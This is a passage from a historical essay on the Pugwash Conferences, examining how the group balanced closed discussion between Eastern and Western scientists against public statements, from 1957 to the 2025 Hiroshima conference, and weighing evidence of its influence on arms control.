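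The argument is weakest in its claim that only public pressure could bring governments to agree. They had reached some of their agreements, such as the 1972 convention on biological weapons, without a mass movement. Public opinion could also put pressure on Washington or London in ways that it could not on Moscow. Gottstein wrote only that it influenced decision-makers "at least in some parts of the world". Pressure that works on one side alone amounts to asking that side to disarm first, which its hawks can easily argue against. The public may also want more weapons. American voters had just elected Reagan, who had promised to rearm.

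Epstein's proposal was milder than his slogan. He asked for information and education and did not ask Pugwash to let reporters into its sessions, so it could have done most of what he wanted while keeping them closed. He wanted the public to push governments towards disarmament, which is advocacy. Gottstein also wanted to inform the public, but so that people would lose their unjustified fears. He thought they needed an unbiased picture of the political forces on both sides, as well as the facts about weapons. A scientist who supplied this would be an honest broker for the public.

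### The statement of July 1957

Pugwash spoke to the public from the beginning. The first conference ended on 10 July 1957, and Pugwash released a statement at four o'clock the next afternoon (Pugwash, 1957). The statement summarised the conclusions of three attached committee reports, on the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibility of scientists.

The scientists judged that fallout from the tests so far was a small hazard compared with natural ones, though it needed watching because some areas received much more than others. A general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright. If the bombs were "dirty", meaning they produced heavy fallout, hundreds of millions more would die later. Nations therefore had to abolish war, not merely limit its weapons. In the meantime even small agreements were worth having, because confidence was more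 likely to grow from small beginnings than to appear suddenly. They thought the greatest danger was a local war between two smaller countries in which the United States and the Soviet Union intervened on opposite sides.

The third committee listed eleven beliefs that the scientists shared. The last was that science develops best when it is free from "any doctrine imposed from the outside". Rotblat found it noteworthy that scientists from countries with rigid official dogmas had accepted this. A joint text could evidently contain more than Calogero's argument suggests. But the sentence mentions no country or specific doctrine, so a Soviet scientist could sign it and leave readers to decide whom it was about.

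The scientists wrote with unusual frankness that they had tried not to sharpen the differences between nations, for instance through "emphasis on technical considerations unwelcome to one or other" of the two blocs. This is an odd admission for scientists, since the public had reason to listen to them only if they reported technical facts regardless of who disliked them.

The press release describes the statement as "unanimously adopted" by the scientists named on it, but it names only 20 of the 22 participants. It leaves out the two who had not agreed, Szilard and John Foster, a Canadian physicist whom Eaton had invited. Rotblat attributes Foster's abstention largely to personal reasons and Szilard's to a general habit of abstaining from public statements. But at the time, Szilard objected specifically to the passage on bomb tests. Rotblat also remembered the drafting as easier than Szilard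 did, with the Western and Soviet scientists quickly settling an apparent disagreement about fallout.

### The Vienna Declaration

The Continuing Committee planned the Kitzbühel conference of September 1958 to broaden the movement considerably, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Third Pugwash Conference* (1958). A circular letter by Russell (1959) gives seventy participants from twenty countries. This is the better figure, since the list of names printed with the declaration has close to seventy entries. Three American members of the committee later wrote of 80 participants, in a letter reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960), but they may have counted some of the observers and relatives, whom Pugwash admitted for the first time.

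The declaration grew out of the eleven shared beliefs of 1957. Russell writes in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that everyone at Kitzbühel accepted it except one person, who abstained. He doesn't name the person, but Szilard is the obvious guess. Szilard's name on the printed list is little evidence against this, because the list covers participants in general.

The scientists began from the fact that nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Even if governments scrapped their bombs, each side in a major war would suspect the other of building new ones and feel compelled to do the same. A major industrial power could start accumulating them in less than a year. Because local wars might grow into major ones, the scientists concluded that mankind had to eliminate all wars. This is a very distant political aim, but it rests on a technical premise that is hard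 to dispute.

Other parts were more practical. The scientists ranked possible agreements by how hard they would be to verify. A network of detecting stations could monitor a ban on bomb tests. A halt to weapons production would be harder to check, and a full count of existing stocks harder still, so completely reliable controls on far-reaching disarmament were "perhaps impossible". This is close to an honest broker's work, since a government could use the ranking whatever policy it preferred. But the scientists moved into advocacy in the same passage when they hoped for an early end to all tests.

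They had also changed their tone about tests. In 1957 they had described the hazard as small, but now, relying on a United Nations scientific committee's report, they wrote that tests would claim "a significant number of victims". Both descriptions can be true, since a tiny risk to each of several billion people adds up to many deaths, but they give readers very different impressions. To their credit, the scientists explained that the estimate assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation could do harm, that some experts disagreed, and that they were adopting the more pessimistic view out of prudence.

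The declaration ends with a reason for going public that doesn't depend on Epstein's. Scientists learn of new dangers before other people do, so they have a duty to explain them. This duty would hold even if public opinion never influenced a government, because people are entitled to know what may kill them. But it is a stronger reason to explain the effects of a bomb than to recommend a policy, and the declaration does a good deal of both.

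On the morning of 20 September the conference proclaimed its declaration at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, where the president of Austria opened the meeting. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) lists Russell, Powell, Topchiev, the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring and Eaton among the other speakers. Russell recalled that his grandfather had argued for peace at a congress in Vienna during the Crimean War but had been overruled. About 10,000 people attended the mass meeting later that day in the Stadthalle, a large public hall, but Russell, who had wanted mass meetings more than anyone, was unable to go.

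The participants did not want to do this regularly. In recommendations that Russell's committee printed with the declaration, they said that the most important function of the meetings was a frank exchange of views and that they preferred meetings smaller than the one at Kitzbühel.

The committee then sent the declaration to about 35,000 scientists with its second questionnaire, which listed "large open meetings directed at influencing world opinion" as an option. Sachse reports that an overwhelming majority of the Soviet scientists favoured such meetings, while most of the Western scientists who replied preferred small conferences or study groups. The response rate was 83 percent in the Soviet Union and only 20 percent in the West. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the survey there and probably counted the answers too, so the result may reflect official policy more than what Soviet scientists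 thought. Soviet leaders risked little from open meetings, because they could control what their own public heard and the pressure would fall mainly on the West.

### The quarrel with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton believed in publicity even more than Russell did. Since 1955 he had invited educators, writers and other thinkers to conferences at his house in Pugwash, and he treated the scientists' meeting as one of the series. He wanted people from the humanities to join the scientists, and he wanted them all to call for peace with the Soviet Union and an end to the arms race. The scientists' leaders, especially the Americans, preferred low-key statements on narrower questions.

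Eaton had a good argument for inviting people who weren't scientists. In the 1957 statement, the scientists conceded that they had special competence only on the scientific and technical side of atomic energy. A historian has as much right as a physicist to call for the abolition of war, since that call is not a technical finding.

Newspapers mistook Eaton's opinions for those of Pugwash, and he did little to correct them. On American television in May 1958, he claimed that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than Hitler's had been. The next year he called for the United States to dismiss its secretary of state, recognise communist China and sign a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. He issued a press statement discussing the second Pugwash conference, although the committee had decided not to publish any documents from it. Rotblat recalls that Eaton, who hosted the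 August 1959 conference, insisted on changing the wording of its public statement. A month later Eaton urged the committee to endorse a disarmament plan that Khrushchev had just presented at the United Nations. Rabinowitch objected that Pugwash could bring scientists from both sides together only if it avoided statements that seemed to favour one side.

Rabinowitch had already explained the difficulty to Rotblat that May, in a letter that Sachse quotes. Pugwash could try to rouse scientists and influence public opinion without caring whether it seemed respectable. But if it also wanted to carry messages between governments, it needed the trust of the "establishments".

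In 1960 the Soviet Union awarded Eaton its Lenin Peace Prize. That September a news agency reported that he had said "his" scientists' conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and two other American committee members, the chemist Harrison Brown and the biologist Bentley Glass, replied in a letter to the newspapers, which also appeared in the FAS newsletter. They wrote that the conferences were "not 'Mr. Eaton's Conferences'" because scientists had started them and an international committee planned and ran them. They thanked Eaton for paying for three of the first five, but said that because of his "increasingly active and controversial role in political affairs" he could attend in future only as a guest. The committee had never explored holding a conference in the United States, so the State Department could not have prevented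 one. They also intended to propose a new name, to avoid further confusion with his meetings.

The Soviet members were less worried. Topchiev thought an efficient public relations officer could correct any wrong impressions, though Sachse points out that he faced no hostile press at home. She links the timing of the break to the American presidential election. Several American scientists had withdrawn from the Moscow conference during the campaign, and Jerome Wiesner, a likely science adviser if Kennedy won, told the committee that the Americans had spent two years seeking their government's support. The letter therefore looks like an attempt to protect both neutrality and access to Washington. These aims can conflict, because a group that mediates between two governments shouldn't choose its associates to suit one of them.

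Rotblat later admitted that Eaton's political aims had come to seem "modest and prosaic". American governments eventually recognised China and pursued détente. But the scientists could object to Eaton's campaign even where they agreed with it, because he was using their shared reputation without asking them.

### Russell's division of labour

Russell came to think that public appeals and closed meetings could both continue if separate organisations ran them. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in January 1958, with Russell as president and Rotblat on its first executive committee. According to Rotblat, the two men had a serious conversation soon afterwards. Russell felt that the campaign and Pugwash might sometimes diverge, and that it would be wasteful for both men to be active in both. Rotblat left the campaign's committee after about a month to concentrate on Pugwash. Underwood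 also describes the campaign as taking public positions while Pugwash worked essentially in private.

Russell himself gives some support for this. In an article of April 1958, quoted in McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he wrote that eminent men from both sides had come to the first conference in a friendly spirit, "not to haggle and bargain". This mattered more to him than the detailed work of its committees. He could evidently value a private meeting for its own sake while wanting someone else to speak out publicly.

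The arrangement gives advocacy to one body and brokering to another, so the campaign can speak without Soviet physicists' consent and the closed meeting doesn't have to agree on a position. But Russell did not separate the two strictly. He remained chairman of the Pugwash committee while he was president of the campaign, so a suspicious official could easily connect them. And Pugwash held the Vienna meeting, its most public event until then, several months after his conversation with Rotblat.

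As Russell moved on to direct action against nuclear weapons, he had less time for Pugwash. In his autobiography, excerpted in Pugwash History (2010), he writes that he felt he had become "rather disreputable in the eyes of the more conservative scientists". Before speaking at the 1962 London conference, he warned his friends that the audience might hiss. Instead, he was told, everyone gave him a standing ovation except Lord Hailsham, the British minister for science, who "sat tight". Despite the ovation, the same conference instructed the committee to hold only small specialised meetings for the next four or five years, according to Physics Today's *Pugwash 1962*.

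Russell's solution needed a public campaign on each side. Britain had the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, but the Soviet Union allowed no independent equivalent, so public campaigning could work only in the West.

Only a body like Pugwash could offer the public findings that scientists from both East and West had agreed on. Russell notes that its 1957 findings on fallout were probably the first such agreement on the effects of nuclear tests. A British campaign could quote such findings, but it could not have produced any that carried the names of both American and Soviet scientists. If Pugwash had left all public speech to others, the public would have heard plenty of demands for disarmament but very few findings that scientists from both sides accepted.

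## The compromise: closed sessions and statements by the governing body

By 1981 Pugwash had a compromise between closed discussion and public speech. Its working sessions stayed closed, and its governing body made any public statements. The Pugwash Council made them at the annual conferences, and the Executive Committee made them at smaller meetings. Rotblat defended this arrangement in "Should Pugwash go Public?", one of the papers he brought to the Rehovot symposium.

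### What "going public" could mean

Rotblat's paper in the Pugwash newsletter distinguishes two meanings of "going public" that the rest of the debate tended to blur. The phrase could mean becoming a pressure group that appeals to public opinion, or it could mean letting the public and the press into the meetings. A group can do either without the other, by debating in secret and campaigning on the results, or by admitting reporters and never taking a position. Epstein wanted the appeal to public opinion but had not asked for reporters in the sessions.

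Rotblat was closer to Epstein on the appeal to public opinion than his conclusions suggest. He was convinced that Western governments would do nothing to limit the arms race "unless forced by public opinion", and he welcomed the mass movements then growing in Europe, but he didn't think Pugwash should lead them. He wanted Pugwash to supply the movements with facts and to keep the East–West debate on arms control up to date, so that governments would have a blueprint ready when they decided to negotiate.

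He also wanted Pugwash scientists to educate themselves. He admitted that many had once been experts on nuclear weapons, but by 1981 most were "pure academics" who could not judge the claims weapons scientists made for new projects. If so, Pugwash's statements had lost some of the authority that had made them worth issuing.

On who could attend, he listed five options:

- open every meeting to the public and the media;
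- open the annual conferences, but not the symposia and workshops;
- open only the plenary sessions of the annual conferences;
- open only some of those plenary sessions;
- open nothing.

Pugwash could also admit journalists but not the public under any of these options except the last. Rotblat chose to open some plenary sessions. He saw no role for the public in working sessions, where they presumably could not speak, and he doubted that anyone could stop people with pet ideas from trying to speak anyway.

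Journalists were harder to rule out, because Pugwash wanted publicity. But if it invited them for that purpose, it could hardly dictate what they wrote. In the failed trial, by contrast, science writers had to follow Pugwash's usual rules on reporting, and they produced little extra coverage. Rotblat doesn't link the low coverage to the rules, but journalists have very little to offer an editor if they can't report who said what.

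An open plenary session avoids the problem because everyone knows in advance that it is open. Rotblat had in mind set speeches on a topical subject, followed by discussion from the floor, as at an evening session of the 1977 Munich conference. Speakers don't think aloud in set speeches, so an audience does little harm. He also suggested releasing conference statements at a special open session, and holding public meetings alongside workshops, with speakers who held a range of views.

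Little of this was new. Pugwash already opened at least one plenary session at each annual conference, and the media took little notice of its closing statements. Rotblat thought critics were wrong to call Pugwash secretive and could more fairly complain that it made poor use of its opportunities to speak publicly.

### Who writes the statement

Opening a few sessions did not settle who should write the public statements. Participants had usually tried to agree on a text themselves. Szilard had complained in 1957 about the hours this took, and the complaint persisted. Martin Kaplan, who ran Pugwash and edited its newsletter, wrote in July 1981 that recent meetings had been avoiding this "time-consuming and often sterile task". If a public statement seemed necessary, the Executive Committee or the Council would agree on the wording. One or two participants would write a personal account of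 the discussion for the newsletter.

Pugwash arrived at this practice gradually. In March 1979, a workshop in Baden, Austria, discussed how the arms race affected poor countries. According to the Pugwash newsletter of that May, the participants drafted a report, and the Executive Committee adopted it with minor amendments as a Pugwash statement. This made the committee responsible for the text, although the participants still had to write it.

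Every earlier workshop in the series on chemical weapons had adopted a consensus report. In April 1981 the participants spent less time on the report and more on discussion, so the report was shorter and left out much of what they had said. Two participants, Robinson and Lohs, supplemented it with a note of their personal impressions. They wrote in the note, but not in the agreed report, that some participants had avoided political questions as no business of Pugwash while others had suggested ideas for new negotiations.

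Drafting by consensus is slow because every participant must accept every sentence. Suppose each of 24 participants has a 95 percent chance of accepting a given sentence, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. For a committee of six, it is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. In practice, people from the same bloc tend to object to the same sentences, so the real difference is probably smaller. But a large group will still reject many sentences that almost all its members like, and the ones it accepts are likely to be bland.

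The new practice did not apply to the working groups at the annual conferences, which kept drafting collective reports. Kaplan called the drafting a "frequently futile battle of words" and doubted that there was a completely satisfactory solution. He pointed readers to a proposal by the physicists Rudolf Peierls of Oxford and Carlo Schaerf of Rome, who found many of the reports repetitious and superficial.

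Peierls and Schaerf divided a typical report into points on which the group agreed, disagreements that the discussion had clarified, and topics that the group had only discussed. They wanted the group to approve only the points of agreement, which they hoped would be brief. A rapporteur, appointed no later than the start of the conference, would describe the rest in an account that he signed and took responsibility for. Two or more people with different views would usually work together to draft the passages on clarified disagreements.

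This is a good proposal because a signed account can preserve the disagreements that a joint statement leaves out. Those disagreements are most of what an honest broker has to offer. A minister learns little from reading that experts from both blocs want fewer missiles, but if he reads exactly why they disagree about inspections, he may see an option he hadn't considered.

Most participants at the Rehovot symposium broadly endorsed the compromise. They re-emphasised privacy and a low profile, and recommended that only the Council or the Executive Committee make public statements, that Pugwash hold public meetings alongside its closed ones, and that working groups put less emphasis on drafting. They also wanted to publish the best papers in a refereed annual and send selected reports to governments, armed services, parliamentary committees and newspapers. Their views were meant to prepare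 for the Warsaw conference of 1982, which would set policy for the next five years.

One recommendation was that Pugwash should, where appropriate, "make its views known as widely as possible". This is hard to reconcile with Calogero's principle that there should be no Pugwash line. If the participants don't share a view, the views that Pugwash makes known must be those of its governing body.

### The Geneva workshop of May 1981

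The workshop on nuclear forces in Europe, held in Geneva on 23 and 24 May 1981, illustrates the new practice, because the newsletter printed both an official statement and a personal account of the meeting.

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. In a background paper for the workshop, Calogero expected the deployment to consist of 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles, all able to strike deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was already deploying its SS-20 missiles, which threatened Western Europe, at a rate of one a week. In February 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed that both sides stop deploying new medium-range missiles while they negotiated.

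NATO and the United States had rejected the moratorium by the time the workshop met. Calogero thought they should have accepted it, but he also explained why they might feel cheated. Before NATO's decision, the Soviet side had turned down the same idea because only the Soviet Union had deployments to stop. By 1981 it had perhaps a hundred more SS-20s, and a moratorium would have stopped NATO from deploying anything in reply.

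The Executive Committee counted 13 countries among the 24 participants, though the addresses on the printed list cover 14. The committee was meeting in Geneva at the same time and issued a three-paragraph statement. It noted that the participants had come "in their personal and unofficial capacities", then made three requests in its own name. It asked the two powers to resume negotiations quickly on both strategic weapons and nuclear forces in Europe, and asked each to halt its deployment of medium-range weapons in Europe unilaterally in the meantime. It also asked them not to increase their nuclear forces in Europe while preparing for or holding the talks.

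Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the personal account. He named none of the speakers, but he recorded much that the committee left out.

| Subject | Executive Committee's statement | Feld's account |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the arsenals | "Grossly excessive" on both sides | Consensus that they are excessive; talk of cutting strategic forces by half, or even to a tenth |
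| Role of the new missiles in Europe | A danger to the security of both sides | Some participants think their role is mainly political and symbolic, which makes agreement harder |
| Brezhnev's moratorium | No mention | Welcome, as a way to help negotiations begin |
| NATO's willingness to negotiate | No mention | Also welcome, but some participants suspect it is cosmetic |
| Protests in Western Europe | No mention | Participants disagree about whether they will help |
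| Poland | No mention | A domestic matter, which should remain one |

The participants' most important disagreement was about the protests. Some supported them and thought they would make it practically impossible for NATO to deploy its missiles, especially if the Soviet Union temporarily suspended its own deployments. Others worried that public pressure affected the West much more than the East, and that a backlash might lead Western governments to make more hawkish decisions. Epstein, who was in Geneva, argued for public pressure in Rehovot a few days later. The committee's statement gave no indication that Pugwash participants disagreed about whether such pressure did any good.

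Even a personal account could tone down what a participant had written. Calogero had warned in his paper that a Soviet invasion of Poland, where the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government, might end any hope of arms control for a generation. In his account, Feld reduced this to a remark that the events were essentially domestic and should stay that way, which Western and Soviet readers could each take as a warning to the other side. Feld alone was responsible for the account, but a consensus report would have contained the same kind of sentence.

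The committee also went beyond what Feld recorded when it asked both powers to unilaterally halt their medium-range deployments in Europe. Feld did not report any agreement on this. He mentioned "great scope for unilateral moves by both sides", but in a passage about strategic weapons. The committee may have known that most participants would support the request, but it presented the request as its own.

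The request was formally the same for both powers, but its effects would have been less equal. NATO's missiles were not yet in place, so a halt on both sides would have looked much like the moratorium that Brezhnev had proposed and NATO had rejected. By Calogero's account, the Pugwash workshop of April 1980 had already urged both sides not to change the "balance" of nuclear forces in Europe during negotiations, ten months before Brezhnev's speech. That position favoured neither side in 1980 but could look pro-Soviet a year later, although Pugwash had barely changed it.

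The wording changed slightly. In December 1980 the workshop asked the powers not to change the "level" of their forces. In May 1981 the committee asked them not to *increase* it. This was an improvement, because a promise not to change the level would also rule out reductions. But the committee said it was reaffirming the conclusion of the earlier meetings, and its wording was not quite what their participants had recommended.

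### Whether the disclaimer protected anyone

Each issue of the newsletter carried a notice on its contents page that reports of meetings "represent the views of the individuals attending", while the Council or its Executive Committee occasionally issued official statements on behalf of Pugwash. This protected Pugwash better than it protected the participants, because the notice attributed each report's views to those attending, including any who disagreed with the report.

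The committee's practice of speaking in its own name gave participants better protection. Tønne Huitfeldt, a Norwegian lieutenant general who commanded allied forces at Bodø, attended the Geneva workshop. His alliance had decided to deploy the missiles that the committee wanted to stop. The newsletter printed his name and rank on one page and the committee's statement on the next. If a superior in Oslo had asked about the statement, Huitfeldt could have pointed out that he had not signed it and that its first paragraph described him as a private individual. A politician who wanted to embarrass him could still have questioned his attendance.

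Huitfeldt had attended a Pugwash symposium in Helsinki in 1979, and he came to Geneva even though the newsletter had published the earlier workshops' appeals to both sides. But one general's attendance is weak evidence about how many people the appeals deterred, since those people would not appear on any list of participants.

How well this protects participants depends on who reads the statement. A foreign ministry can find out which body adopted a text, but newspapers are less careful. The Pugwash Council alone adopted the Hiroshima Declaration, which it issued at the end of its November 2025 conference. *Scientists Call for Abolition of N-Weapons* (Jiji Press, 2025) attributed it to "scientists and scholars from around the globe" and called it a joint declaration. The Japan Times (2025) had already reported that the scientists and other experts at the conference were due to adopt it. The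 Hiroshima Prefecture government correctly named the Council in its own report. Participants are therefore fairly safe if they mainly fear their government, but not if they have to worry about voters or a hostile press.

A statement by the governing body does not remove the bias by omission that Calogero feared, because the Council's members also come from countries that allow different amounts of criticism. In his paper for Rehovot, Emelyanov praised the Council's 1977 declaration for warning about new weapons. He named the neutron bomb and the cruise missile, both of which the Soviet Union was then attacking as American projects. He may have picked out the examples that suited him. Even so, a smaller drafting group can agree more easily, but its statement will not necessarily be more balanced.

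Kaplan admitted at Rehovot that Pugwash had often "fallen between two stools" in trying to keep its discussions private while informing the public as widely as possible. The Geneva workshop is an example, because Pugwash gave up some of its privacy there and got very little publicity in return. The committee left the participants' disagreements out of its public statement, but a newsletter that few outsiders read printed them alongside a list of everyone who attended.

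Kaplan raised this as a problem but did not offer an answer. According to the Pugwash newsletter of January 1979, the Executive Committee could not agree on how far to "go public" and put off the question until its next session.

The compromise saved time and gave participants some protection. It served the public less well, and Pugwash could easily have improved on it by sending accounts like Feld's to newspapers. These accounts named no speakers, so newspaper publication would have exposed participants little more than the newsletter already did. Readers would have learned what informed people from both blocs disagreed about, which was harder to find in 1981 than appeals for negotiations.

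### The rules today

Pugwash's closed discussions have since become more private. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) describes how the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, who became secretary-general in 2002, turned its attention to regional conflicts where nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction were a danger, especially in the Middle East and South Asia. He had wide freedom to do this because the secretary-general proposes agendas, speakers and participants. He also kept in constant personal contact with influential people in the countries concerned. Some older members disliked the change because they thought Pugwash should focus on East–West arms control.

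Simonen sits on the Pugwash Council, and the book is openly sympathetic to Cotta-Ramusino's work. Christiansen and Simonen began their project in 2022 because they realised that much of this work was not "widely known nor even documented", and the people who remembered it were growing old. Private diplomacy that leaves so few records is hard to assess, even for the organisation that conducts it, a problem overlooked in the debate of 1981.

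Meanwhile the Council has continued to issue public statements. Those listed on the Pugwash website include a declaration from the 1988 conference at Dagomys in the Soviet Union, and later texts on nuclear proliferation, the Middle East and NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe.

The 2025 Hiroshima conference followed Rotblat's advice and was more open than he had asked for. Its programme lists thirteen open plenary sessions and nine closed ones (Pugwash, 2025). The open sessions covered subjects such as disarmament, the consequences of nuclear war and new technology. Seven of the closed sessions dealt with conflicts in the Middle East, Europe and Northeast Asia, and the other two were reports by Pugwash's own officers. This division is sensible because a talk on the climate after a nuclear war can be given just as well in public, while a former Ukrainian foreign minister and a Russian security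 analyst on the same panel may well speak more freely without an audience.

The programme names the speakers even at closed sessions, so outsiders can now find out who spoke. Pugwash (2025) even posted the video and text of a closed-session speech by Javad Zarif, a former foreign minister of Iran, on its conference page. Presumably he agreed to this and nobody broke a confidence. But a speech that a politician is happy to publish is probably not the unguarded talk that closed sessions are supposed to protect.

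The working groups still have no common way of reporting, more than forty years after Kaplan complained about their drafting. *Working Group 3* (Niu, Ikegami and colleagues, 2025) is a "Summary of Discussions" on Asia and the Pacific published under its authors' names, much as Peierls and Schaerf had suggested. *Working Group 1* (Pugwash, 2025) makes six recommendations on disarmament, with arguments for each, and comes from a group in which an American and a Russian shared each of the two leading roles. The second group's report (Pugwash, 2025) uses the old collective voice, with phrases such as "The Working Group noted". In it, some participants suggest that the countries in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stop requiring full consensus for their decisions, because it so often prevents progress.

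In Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), the Council is an issue advocate. It asserts that nuclear deterrence offers "no real security", calls on states to adopt no first use (a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons), and wants them to stop relying on nuclear weapons altogether. Calogero wanted hawks at the meetings and no Pugwash position. Hawks may still come, but Pugwash now has a position on deterrence, which most of them regard as the foundation of their countries' security.

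The Council also decided to issue a declaration before the discussion took place. Pugwash scheduled the announcement in a programme dated 15 October, more than two weeks before the conference opened. This spares the participants a fight over wording, but the more of the text the Council settles beforehand, the less the discussion can influence it. Szilard had also wanted to settle the type of text in advance, but he wanted a list of topics and views, whereas the Council planned to declare its own position.

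In a longer statement after the conference, Pugwash (2025) separated the two kinds of content more carefully. The Council "takes note" of the topics that the working groups discussed and refers readers to their reports. It then takes its own positions, some of them very specific. For example, it would allow Iran limited uranium enrichment under permanent inspection if Iran gave up its stockpile enriched to 60 percent and received sanctions relief in return. It also says that states should "seriously explore" a policy of no first use, which is milder than its position in the declaration that they should adopt one.

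The Council avoids naming culprits in both texts. It writes that the war in Ukraine has revived nuclear coercion without saying who is responsible, and it condemns attacks on nuclear facilities without identifying the attackers. This may be ordinary diplomatic tact, but it may also be as much as the Council can agree on, since its members include a former Russian ambassador. Readers have to work out the names themselves, as they did with the 1957 sentence about imposed doctrines.

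Participants can disown these positions, but the officers of Pugwash can't, and they conduct much of its private diplomacy. Hussain Al-Shahristani, the president, chaired Zarif's closed session on the Monday and announced the declaration on the Wednesday. Karen Hallberg, the secretary-general, chaired a closed session between a former Israeli prime minister and a former Palestinian foreign minister. That same year, Al-Shahristani and Hallberg had both signed the plea for the total abolition of nuclear weapons that Pugwash (2025) issued for the anniversary of the bombings. A government that wants a neutral messenger can easily look up their views.

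Perhaps this matters less than Calogero expected. People can trust someone to carry a message accurately even if they don't share his opinions. On that same Monday in Hiroshima, a retired Israeli colonel and Iran's deputy foreign minister spoke one after the other in closed sessions, although the Council had been publishing its opinions for decades.

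## Did private discussion change what governments did?

Defenders of Pugwash have long said that governments acted on the messages its participants carried. They usually cite the 1963 test ban treaty, a secret approach to North Vietnam in 1967, the 1972 treaty on missile defence and the treaty banning chemical weapons.

Participants were the first to make most of these claims. The Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista notes in his commentary for Kraft and Sachse that until the mid-1990s the main historian of Pugwash was Rotblat, who had also run it. Evangelista looked for evidence of the scientists' influence in Soviet archives, the historian Paul Rubinson did the same in American ones, and the German political scientist Bernd Kubbig studied the missile defence talks. Their work is a useful check on the participants' memories but is not fully independent of them. Evangelista used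 interviews as well as documents, and he says the earlier academic studies, including Kubbig's, also relied partly on interviews.

### Sealed boxes and the test ban

A ban on nuclear tests needs a way to detect violations. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but they may detect an underground test only as a tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the Soviet Union's many earthquakes. In 1958 experts from both blocs, meeting officially in Geneva, recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 manned stations on land, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded foreign staff and inspectors as likely spies, while American leaders thought a ban without them would invite cheating.

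At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, a small group of American and Soviet scientists suggested a way to do without the foreign staff. Engineers would seal automatic seismometers in boxes that nobody could open without leaving a trace. The host country would install them on its own territory and return them at intervals to an international body, which would check the seals and read the records. These "black boxes" would show whether a country was honestly reporting the data from its own seismic stations. They would also leave fewer tremors unexplained, reducing the need for inspections.

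The idea reached the top of the Soviet government within about three months. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year, and he credited the idea for the stations to the scientists at Pugwash.

The scientists had made the proposal public that autumn, however, and diplomats at the Geneva disarmament conference were debating it before Khrushchev wrote. Private discussion can therefore explain how the scientists came to agree on the idea, but not how it reached the Kremlin, which could have learned of it from public sources.

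Private discussion may not even explain the agreement. The historian Fabian Lüscher, also writing in Kraft and Sachse, found that Soviet participants travelled with directives and reported to the Communist Party when they returned. It would have been risky for them to sign a scheme for foreign instruments on Soviet soil without some sign that Moscow would tolerate it. They may have persuaded their government, or their government may have used them to test a concession it was already considering. In the second case, Pugwash would still have been useful for testing Soviet policy, but it would not have caused that policy.

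The offer led to haggling over numbers. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten, and that three stations were too few. By the spring of 1963 the Americans and British had reduced their demand to seven inspections and wanted seven automatic stations. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three inspections or three stations, and then withdrew its offer of inspections.

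The treaty that the governments signed in August 1963 avoided the problem because it did not ban underground tests, which the scientists had designed the boxes for. Pugwash gets credit for this treaty more often than for any other, but the treaty did not include the best-known Pugwash proposal of the period.

A better case for influence rests on one man, Jerome Wiesner. According to Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, Wiesner went straight from the 1958 conference at Lac Beauport to President Eisenhower's science advisers and told them that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviet side was willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. Weeks later he became Kennedy's science adviser. In a 1987 letter, he recalled that his contacts with Soviet scientists "were very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear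 test-ban".

Wiesner was well placed to judge, since he had attended the conferences and worked in the White House. Rubinson, who has no obvious reason to flatter Pugwash, agrees that its influence in the United States was greatest around the time of the treaty. But Rubinson's documents are better evidence that Pugwash scientists had access to the government than that they changed what it did. Wiesner had reached his view of the security risks by 1958 and could have defended it without having met any Soviet scientists. Pugwash gave him information about what the Soviet side might accept, which was useful to an adviser but not enough on its own to produce a treaty.

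That information also had limits. Less than a year after the Moscow conference, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. During the 1963 Senate hearings on the treaty, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was planning the tests. The scientists may well have been sincere and not known about the plans, but even a sincere assurance was of little use to an American president if the person giving it didn't know what his own government intended.

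There are also strong rival explanations for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis came between the London conference and Khrushchev's letter, and it gave both leaders an urgent reason to improve relations. Evangelista attributes government action on fallout to public alarm rather than to consensus among experts, who disagreed about how dangerous fallout was and how many inspections would deter cheating. From October 1962 to August 1963, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, also carried private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, so the two men could have sounded each other out without Pugwash.

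### Missile defence

The claim about missile defence is more ambitious, because it is true only if the scientists changed how a government thought. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was working on missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Many American arms control specialists had come to think such weapons dangerous, although most people would call them harmless or even humane. A simple example can show why the specialists were worried.

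Suppose each side has 1,000 nuclear missiles and a defence that can stop 200. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, since 800 missiles still get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 850 of its enemy's missiles on the ground, its defence can stop all 150 that remain for retaliation. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first in a crisis, and to build more missiles in quieter times so that enough will survive. Limiting defences removes both incentives, but it also means each country deliberately leaves its own people exposed.

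Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented an argument of this kind at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of deterrence by mutual destruction, and the Americans "worked hard to persuade them" that both sides should limit or ban missile defences.

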